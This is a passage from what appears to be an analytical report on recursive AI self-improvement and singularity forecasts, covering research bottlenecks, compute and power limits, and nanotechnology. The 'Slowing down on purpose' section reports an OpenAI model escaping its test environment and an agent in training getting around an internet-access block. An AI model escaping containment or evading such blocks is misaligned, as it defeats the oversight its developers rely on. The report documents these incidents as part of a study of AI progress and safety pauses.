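Even a company with plenty of chips might not be able to keep all its AI researchers usefully busy. In Jones's model, doubling their number speeds up progress by the same proportion whether the company goes from ten to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026).

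He argues that two factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper add only one paper to what people know. Engineers also could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them there were, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them, test them and use the results to plan the next round.

The limit at any moment depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which means the tools for dividing research into separate jobs, coordinating them and combining the results. One example is a simulator accurate enough for engineers to test many factory layouts at once, and another is the software with which Anthropic runs teams of AI agents. He works out what follows once AI has taken over research:

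- If these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the limit never matters and the standard model holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once and no explosion follows.

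Part of the problem is that training a model consists largely of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company train more models side by side, but finishing one model sooner takes faster chips or some other technical advance. This limit would also help keep Ord's generation time above zero.

A million researchers are also useful only if they work on different things and learn from each other's results. AI has a big advantage here, since every copy can start with the same knowledge and read the others' notes without years of training. Trammell thinks the switch from people to AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

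Trammell does not estimate how quickly the tools improve, and says that people have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and a fixed time to work on it, to see when extra agents start to repeat each other's work. Reportedly, 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which suggests that many agents may be able to work together usefully in mathematics, where a program can check each step. But measuring how much the extra agents helped would require knowing how a smaller group, such as a hundred, would have done.

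### Why cheaper AI and more capable AI both matter

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research group, objects to another feature of the standard model. The model adds all research labour into one total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Taken literally, the model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

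He therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow the rest, as in the weak-link argument. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more tasks.

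Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which has to be above 1 for AI research to feed on itself. For efficiency, he estimates that the computing needed for a fixed result has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at the leading companies have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07, just above the threshold.

For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the time people needed for the tasks in METR's tests. If research has the same mix of short and long tasks, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power, which he excludes because he is asking what software could do alone. He gets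 a return of 3.45.

All these inputs are uncertain, so he ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of the runs, both returns were above 1. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and that evidence is poor. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, as it was in 80 per cent of the runs.

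Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. The price of running open models of a fixed quality suggests a gain of about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better chips. Another group retrained old models with and without particular inventions and found that the gain that did not depend on model size was only about 9 per cent a year. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, nearly twice as much as knowing all the other inputs together.

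His model leaves out experiments, so the shortage that worried Whitfill and Wu can't slow progress in it. On the other hand, it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as just a more efficient worker, although such an AI might speed up progress far more than his figures allow.

### What people have measured so far

Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them economists, asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They describe a chain in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop.

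Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability on an index published by Epoch AI, and calculate that the feedback loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 per cent a point since AI companies introduced coding agents. Over ten points, that makes researchers about 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15 per cent. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, though they see evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

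The 9 per cent comes from companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers. If the engineers overestimate that help, as people easily do, the true figure is lower. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation a very loose first draft. They avoid the term recursive self-improvement because some people apply it to any use of AI in building AI, and others only to a loop that runs without people or makes growth accelerate. These different meanings account for some of the disagreement over whether it has started.

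Under the broader meaning, it clearly has. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, compared with less than 5 per cent before the company released a preview of its programming tool, Claude Code. Code per person has risen eightfold. Anthropic does not claim that it has under the narrower meaning. The company's *When AI builds itself* states that AI does not yet design and develop its successor by itself, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

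The amount of code researchers produce is a poor measure of progress, because a researcher can write eight times as much without having better ideas. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic used a more direct measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). They divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had taken it over. Claude "led" under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check individual tasks.

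The index allows a rough test of Tadepalli's estimate for capability. On his figures, six months of growth in time horizons should let AI take over about 70 per cent of the research that still needed people. By Anthropic's count, the share of research that Claude did not lead fell by only about a quarter in that time. With this slower rate, his formula gives a capability return of about 0.8 instead of 3.45, which is too low for an explosion. The comparison is unfavourable to AI, because he estimates what AI could do and Anthropic counts what it actually led. Still, capability may be closer to the threshold than his main estimate suggests.

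OpenAI made a similar announcement in *Research acceleration* in September 2026, saying that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that people had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

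Independent tests of whole research projects are rare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two cases are weak evidence, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But the results fit Wiblin's warning that the messier parts of research could lag behind the coding.

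Anthropic says it has found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is consistent with that, although the top of its range is not. Doubling the pace would be a large effect, but it wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. A company that doubled its speed once and stayed there would have a higher k in the growth equation but the same r.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences explains why fast progress is easy to confuse with self-sustaining progress. He borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics and defines it as the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and below 1, its effect dies away. Extra money and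 chips can make progress fast while the number stays below 1. The number can also rise above 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration, because the effect is small at first.

Cycle length limits how fast the feedback can build up. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra progress from feedback can at most double every six months, however much a company spends. Only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number would speed it up.

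Burtsev also shows that measuring one company at a time can miss the loop. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 of an improvement in that laboratory's next system and 0.5 of one at the other laboratory, which copies the idea. Neither laboratory could sustain the loop alone, but across both, each improvement leads to 1.1 more, so the industry accelerates.

Companies could publish figures that would narrow the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing AI companies spend on running AI models to do research, and they also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces. Ord would require companies to report their generation times. He adds that even good figures might not show whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop and measurements cover only the past.

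### The loop through money

The discussion so far has held the number of chips fixed. In Altman's loop, that number can grow because AI's earnings pay for more computing. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates inside AI companies, letting them train larger models and run more experiments and more AI researchers. It is slower than the software loop, but it could make the process self-sustaining where software improvements alone would not.

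Davidson, Halperin and colleagues tested this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), using a simulation of the whole economy fitted to recent trends in AI. When they assumed that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the research in other fields, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. They found that tasks AI can't yet do don't change this result, as long as AI takes them over fast enough.

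The argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI does all software research, but by Anthropic's own count Claude led only a quarter of the company's model research in August. The money loop also works only while a company with more money can get more chips, electricity and data.

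## Whether the trends will hit a wall

Most forecasts of a singularity extend a growth curve and assume that nothing stops it. They usually extend effective compute, which combines the amount of computing AI developers have with how efficiently their software uses it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, splits the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as it did the year before. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year, which the report rounds down to 10.

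The forecasts depend on this growth continuing until AI can take over its own improvement, and on AI's abilities rising with it. If one factor stalled, the others could continue.

| What stops growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 times | 3 years |
| Spending | 4.5 times | 5 years |
| Algorithms | 3.75 times | 5 years |
| Spending and algorithms | 1.5 times | 17 years |

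A wall in one place would thus add a couple of years, and it would take several at once to turn a forecast of years into one of decades. Several might well come at once, because the factors depend on each other. If factories can't make more chips, extra money only raises the price, and researchers who are short of chips test fewer new algorithms. Developers also need training data and permission to continue.

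### How large a training run could get by 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024 by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates separately how much each possible constraint could limit the size of AI training runs. The computing used in the largest runs had been growing fourfold a year. On that trend, the largest run of 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much as OpenAI probably used for GPT-4.

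| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over several American sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delay inside the model | 150,000 to 5 million times |

A calculation has to pass through a model's layers in order, so each training step takes longer in a larger model, no matter how many chips a company owns.

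Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the trend could probably continue to 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit. But the lower ends of their ranges for electricity, chips and data are below 10,000, so by their estimates it could also stall earlier. David Owen of Epoch reached much the same conclusion a year later in *What Will AI Look Like in 2030?* (2025), and estimated that the leading models would need hundreds of billions of dollars and gigawatts of power by 2030.

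### Chips and memory

Factories print the most advanced chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Wiblin estimates that the number in operation grows by about 20 per cent a year, while the world's AI computing triples. Better chips account for part of the difference. The rest comes from factories switching from phone and laptop processors to AI chips, which can't go on for ever. If AI now takes a fifth of advanced production and better designs multiply computing by 1.5 a year, AI's share would have to grow by two-thirds each year for AI computing to keep tripling. It would reach 100 per cent in a little over three years.

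Prices suggest that demand for computing already exceeds supply. Computing has usually become about 30 per cent cheaper each year, but renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50 per cent more in July 2026 than in December 2025.

Memory has run short too. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that sit right beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. SK Hynix had sold its whole output for 2026 by October 2025. As the three companies moved production towards AI, ordinary memory also became scarce and its price jumped. A new memory factory takes several years to build, so they can do little to raise output quickly. Genewein and colleagues also note that as models grow, chips can spend more time moving data than calculating, and adding chips then helps less and less.

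The physical limits on silicon are further away. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch estimated that today's kind of graphics processor would stop improving between 2027 and 2035. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues calculated that silicon chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the best ones then on sale. Efficiency has been improving by roughly 40 per cent a year, which would bring it to that limit around 2039.

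That date is a problem for Kurzweil's forecast. At the present pace, a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045. Even at Ho's limit, and counting only the simplest kind of calculation, such a machine would draw about two kilowatts. A year's electricity would probably cost more than the machine. Kurzweil expects a new method of computing to have replaced silicon by then, as new methods have replaced exhausted ones before, and his date probably depends on that replacement.

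### Electricity

The power used by the largest AI training runs has been more than doubling each year. In 2025 Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest run of 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 1 gigawatt that a large nuclear reactor supplies.

Some companies are already short of power. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. A month later PJM, which runs the largest American grid, held an auction to secure generating capacity for the year starting in June 2027 and fell 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserve it wanted.

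Companies can solve much of the power problem with money. Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of an AI data centre, so they can pay far more than the usual price for it. Some have installed their own gas turbines. Companies can also split a training run among several sites. But turbine makers have full order books, so these solutions take years, and power shortages seem more likely to delay growth than to end it.

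### Money

Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending for 2026 at about $600 billion. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach $3.75 trillion in 2028, roughly what all American businesses now invest in a year. In 2030 it would be $23 trillion, about a fifth of the world's present output. Spending growth will have to slow before 2030 unless AI makes the whole economy grow faster than it ever has. Forecasters who expect a singularity expect such growth, but they can't assume it to show that spending can keep growing this fast.

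Investors have kept paying because sales have grown fast. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. When he wrote in 2026, it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. Wiblin thinks Anthropic probably charges more than twice what it costs to answer a request, so it can fund research from sales as well as from investors. Its November share sale raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

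These growth rates can't last either. Wiblin calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing as it had in the first half of 2026, it would equal the world's economic output in early 2028.

### Data and algorithms

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that AI developers would use up the world's stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The amount of text in the largest training sets was more than doubling each year, while the web was growing by about 7 per cent a year.

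Developers can also train a model on text that AI has written, but doing this carelessly makes the model worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a better way, similar to how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero searched many moves ahead to find better moves than it would have chosen without searching, then trained on them. A language model can likewise spend a lot of computing on a problem and then learn from its best answers. This method needs less human-written data but more computing. It works best where a program can check the answers, which is why Reed doubts that it will work for most jobs.

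Nobody has calculated how far algorithms can improve. Estimates of their yearly improvement range from threefold to sixfold, and the main danger is that new ideas get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues think this may be a minor problem. They calculate that if effective compute keeps growing at its present rate, a company could run eighteen times as many AI researchers for the same cost after little more than a year. That would match the increase in researchers that kept Moore's law going, though the AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

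Most of the limits on money, chips and power fall around 2030. Clark expects a model to train its own successor by the end of 2028, before most of these limits apply, while Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 comes long after them. If AI research has not become self-sustaining by about 2030, effective compute will probably be growing much more slowly, and a singularity would have to wait for better hardware or a better method.

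### Why progress might slow from 2027

Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, because companies are using up a cheap source of growth. Since late 2024 they have improved their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. At first this took a tiny share of the computing in a training run, so a company could do ten times as much of it without adding much to the total cost. Once it takes as much computing as the rest of the run, another tenfold increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive.

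Ord also argued in 2025, using OpenAI's published charts, that reinforcement learning turns computing into ability very inefficiently. He estimated that the computing used for it would have to grow about a millionfold to match the improvement that once came from making the initial training run a hundred times larger. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated in early 2026 that AI's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027.

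The cheap growth does seem to be ending. Genewein and colleagues write that these later stages of training have begun to use as much computing as the initial stage, or more. If Ord is right, a slowdown should soon appear in the measurements.

### Have the trends bent?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

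From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. In its January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Wiblin and others have since put it at about four months. The update also enlarged the test to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable. METR's well-known graph of AI progress therefore can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

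METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks the results, also explains why a long horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in most jobs. The people whose working times METR uses didn't know the projects beforehand, so they were slower than an experienced employee would be. AI also does much worse when people, rather than a program, judge the quality of the whole result.

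The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 tests in many fields and has no such ceiling. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. By Epoch's estimate, progress sped up by about 90 per cent in 2024, around when the first reasoning models appeared. The rate has since held steady at about 14 points a year.

The index has risen by a steady number of points a year while effective compute has grown tenfold a year, which looks like Vinge's half-serious logarithmic law. But a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests, so we can't tell from this pattern how quickly intelligence itself is growing.

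The index covers released models, and the companies have better ones they have not released. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that these include three whose training finished between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that without the unreleased models, the record could be read as a single jump when Mythos appeared.

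METR also reported seeing no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress. Outsiders can't check this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, the finding makes it less likely that a slowdown has begun at Anthropic, and 2027 will be a better test of Ord's forecast.

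Critics have said before that AI progress was hitting a wall. In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a year before GPT-4 came out. In late 2024 reports spread that making models larger no longer helped much, just as reasoning models were giving developers another way to improve them. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and expected it to take ten years to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin notes that nobody had solved the problems thought to be holding agents back, such as their inability to learn on the job. Developers had mostly used more data and computing power.

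These mistakes are a good reason to doubt the next announcement of a wall. They are weaker evidence that no wall exists, because developers in 2024 could turn to a cheap new method, and Ord argues that this method is now expensive too.

### Walls in the method itself

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that might slow progress beyond human-level AI, along with what might overcome each one. Four are the supply of data, the cost of growth, the rising difficulty of research and a deliberate slowdown. The other three are possible faults in how people build AI today.

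Neural networks trained in the present way may be unable to reach AGI, and one likely gap is the ability to learn from experience. The 8 July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, a test in which models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. A person would get better with practice, but Epoch found little evidence that the models did. In another Epoch test, developed with METR, AI works alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and the best score was 56 per cent. Both results are from the summer, before GPT-6 Astra, and scores on such tests can change within months. The lack of learning matters more than the rebuilding score, since an AI that can't learn from its own experiments would need people to keep training it.

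The second possible fault, which the DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner calls the abstraction barrier, is that models may only be able to recombine existing human ideas. He and his co-authors imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's, all of it from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of a field. Too little text survives from that time to run the experiment, but mathematics can serve as a substitute test. At the end of July AI had solved three of the 50 research problems in an Epoch collection, and according to the 31 July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), even AI's best mathematical work had only applied known techniques. A new theory from an AI would be good evidence against the barrier. Even if the barrier is real, huge numbers of fast copies of a model might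 still get far with existing ideas.

The third, the evaluation problem, is already visible in METR's graph. To improve an AI, developers need to tell which version is better, and that becomes hard once the AI is better than the people judging it. The rules of chess decide who wins, but no such rules exist for good judgement, so an AI that trained its successors on a poor measure might make them better only at scoring well.

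Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much each item on the list matters. Part of their answer to almost every obstacle is that AI itself would generate the data, earn the money, do the research or write the tests. Those answers work only if AI is already good enough to do this when the obstacle arises.

### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies stopped parts of their work several times in 2026. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The company had stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

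On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training and running its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days later. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it had tightened security and, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, would no longer allow internet access during such training.

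No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would start the initial training of its next model in January instead of November. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic had moved more than 100 people from improving its models to safety work. Earlier that month, it had also released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

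None of these pauses changes the trend much. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that delays for six weeks misses about 30 per cent of growth, and it gets most of that back if it goes on buying chips and doing research. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the Epoch index supports this. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, but no model since has held it for much more than three months. Anthropic could therefore lose its lead through a six-week delay without the industry slowing down.

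A lasting rule could change the growth rate itself. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would do so, because it would apply to every new model. OpenAI made a different proposal within hours of his essay. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which people could raise as safety methods improve. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit that relied mainly on perplexity could be easy to get round, since much of the recent progress came from such reasoning.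 The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Amodei still opposes a full stop, which he considers neither possible nor desirable while authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Others want to go further. Wiblin's programme lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies call for an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of AI. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

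The American government has refused to slow down. In September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, also opposed Amodei's call. The administration has encouraged the companies to regulate themselves, and the accord it signed with six of them that month is voluntary. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. This improves the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

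A serious accident could change this quickly, as smaller accidents did at OpenAI. Without one, any slowdown would come mainly from the companies, which have a strong reason to keep it short. OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors because of its pause, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

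## Whether molecular nanotechnology can be built, and how fast AI could get there

Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity probably depends on a successor to silicon chips, and the merger of people with AI that he predicts depends on nanorobots. Molecular nanotechnology could supply both. Many people who expect self-improving AI within years also expect it to produce molecular nanotechnology soon afterwards. They would be wrong about the nanotechnology if it can't be built, or if building it takes laboratory work that AI can't speed up.

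### What Drexler proposed

In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a flask collide at random, and chemists adjust the heat, catalysts and ingredients to favour the reactions they want. Drexler wanted a machine to perform mechanosynthesis, which means holding a reactive molecule, carrying it to a chosen spot and pressing it into place so that a bond forms only there. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in living cells, similarly hold amino acids in position and join them in the order that a gene specifies.

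Drexler's assemblers in *Engines of Creation* were small and mobile. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, he described something more like a factory. Rows of fixed machines, made of stiff, diamond-like material and working in a vacuum, would build small parts and pass them to larger machines for assembly. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looked into the subject in 2015, reports that Drexler is more confident in his analysis of the factory than in that of the assemblers.

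*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists Drexler's main figures. Each machine would perform more than a million placements a second. A factory would make a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) and could double its own machinery in about the same time. Small size makes these speeds possible, because an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second can make a million 100-nanometre moves each second.

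A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. To place them individually in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need about 5 million billion machines, each placing a million atoms per second. The arm that Drexler designed has about four million atoms, so that many arms would weigh less than half a gram.

Self-copying matters most for a singularity. A factory that doubles every 10,000 seconds could grow from a microgram to a kilogram in 30 doublings, or about three and a half days. Such a factory would make building things, normally the slow part of technical change, one of the fastest. Drexler also calculated that computers made this way could carry out 10¹⁶ instructions a second on one watt, which matches Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed.

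### A forecast that failed

In 1986 Drexler expected assemblers in about thirty years, or around 2016, but nobody has built one. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress had stalled because scientists couldn't agree on whether the idea was feasible or how to pursue it. Richard Jones, a British physicist and one of his most careful critics, thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard.

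Hardly anyone has paid for a serious attempt. In 2015 the American government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion but no project aimed at atomically precise manufacturing. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have worked on diamond-building machines since 2000, started a small research network. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, its members contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and $0.8 million a year for the next three years. The failed date is therefore weak evidence about how fast a well-funded project would go. But money was short partly because the technology's early steps yield almost nothing that a company can sell.

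### Fingers, heat and sticky surfaces

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, argued against the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He raised two objections, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. The first was that a machine would have to control about ten atoms around the site of a reaction, and a space a nanometre wide doesn't have room for that many manipulators. The second was that an atom that bonded to a manipulator would not detach when it reached its destination.

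Drexler replied that a tool needs to control only about three atoms, and pointed to experiments in which physicists had already placed atoms one at a time. Their argument ended in a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, where Smalley accused Drexler of scaring children with stories of runaway self-copying machines. Rintamaki thinks Drexler won, but he was planning experiments to advance Drexler's programme, and nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed called the exchange conclusive. Smalley's argument is stronger against a universal assembler, which would need a tool for every possible reaction, than against a factory that uses a few well-chosen ones.

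Jones raised more fundamental objections in his book *Soft Machines* (2004), where he argued that engineers can't simply shrink ordinary machinery. Heat keeps every molecule jiggling, and at this scale the jiggling is large compared with the parts. Parts that touch also tend to stay stuck, because two clean, flat surfaces a third of a nanometre apart pull together with a pressure of roughly 2,000 atmospheres. He pointed out that cells have evolved floppy machines that use both the jiggling and the stickiness.

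Heat makes a machine's tool wobble, and the stiffer the machine, the smaller the wobble. At room temperature, a tool held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.15 nanometres long. In any given direction, the tool would be at least 0.1 nanometres out of place about one time in a million, and doubling the stiffness would make that less than one time in a hundred billion. An arm with a hundredth of the original stiffness, closer to that of a protein, would wobble by about 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of the bond.

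Jones's objection is therefore strong against soft machines but much weaker against stiff ones, which is why Drexler chose diamond-like materials. Rintamaki thinks that *Nanosystems* already deals rigorously with Jones's points about wobble and errors. To reduce sticking, Drexler proposed covering surfaces with hydrogen and designing bearings whose atoms don't line up. Experiments since 2004 have shown that sheets of graphite slide over each other with almost no friction when their atoms don't line up. But nobody yet knows how to build stiff machines, and Jones doubts that people can use soft machines to make them.

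Official reviews did not settle the matter. In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, dismissed the idea in two pages, citing little beyond the exchange with Smalley and one chemist's opinion. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies gave a more careful answer in four pages. It identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" because it had seen no experiments that could test the calculations. It recommended doing such experiments, and Drexler considers that recommendation favourable. Nobody reported any for almost twenty years.

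### Carbon pairs on silicon

A scanning tunnelling microscope brings a sharp metal tip very close to a surface and measures the current that crosses the gap. In 1990 researchers at IBM used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which hardly bond to anything. In 2003 a Japanese team used an atomic force microscope to pick up and put down single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. Chemists still couldn't repeat such reactions reliably, largely because they didn't know how the atoms at the end of the tip were arranged.

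CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company owned by the security printer Canadian Bank Note, got round this by swapping the tip and the sample. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, describe a microscope whose moving part is a silicon chip with a flat plateau tens of nanometres across. Copies of one tall molecule are scattered on the surface below. When the plateau passes over a molecule, the current through that molecule produces an image of the plateau, so each molecule acts as a tip with a known structure. The molecules can also react with the plateau. In a first test, the team used them to pull single hydrogen atoms off the silicon, succeeding in 27 of 28 trials.

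The molecule stands on three legs and has a germanium atom at the top, which holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. In May, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported how they transferred the carbon pair at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero:

1. They covered the plateau with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and used voltage pulses to knock off two neighbouring hydrogen atoms. This left two reactive silicon atoms as the target.
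2. They moved away from the target and raised the voltage until the molecule lost its iodine cap, which made the carbon pair reactive.
3. They lined up the molecule with the target, set the voltage to zero and brought the two together. Each approach went 0.05 nanometres deeper than the last, and they took an image after each one.
4. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they pulled the plateau away. The bond between carbon and germanium broke, and the carbon pair stayed on the plateau.
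5. They moved to a fresh molecule and used it to inspect the result.

They then repeated the process to put a second pair beside the first, and extended each pair into a chain of four carbon atoms.

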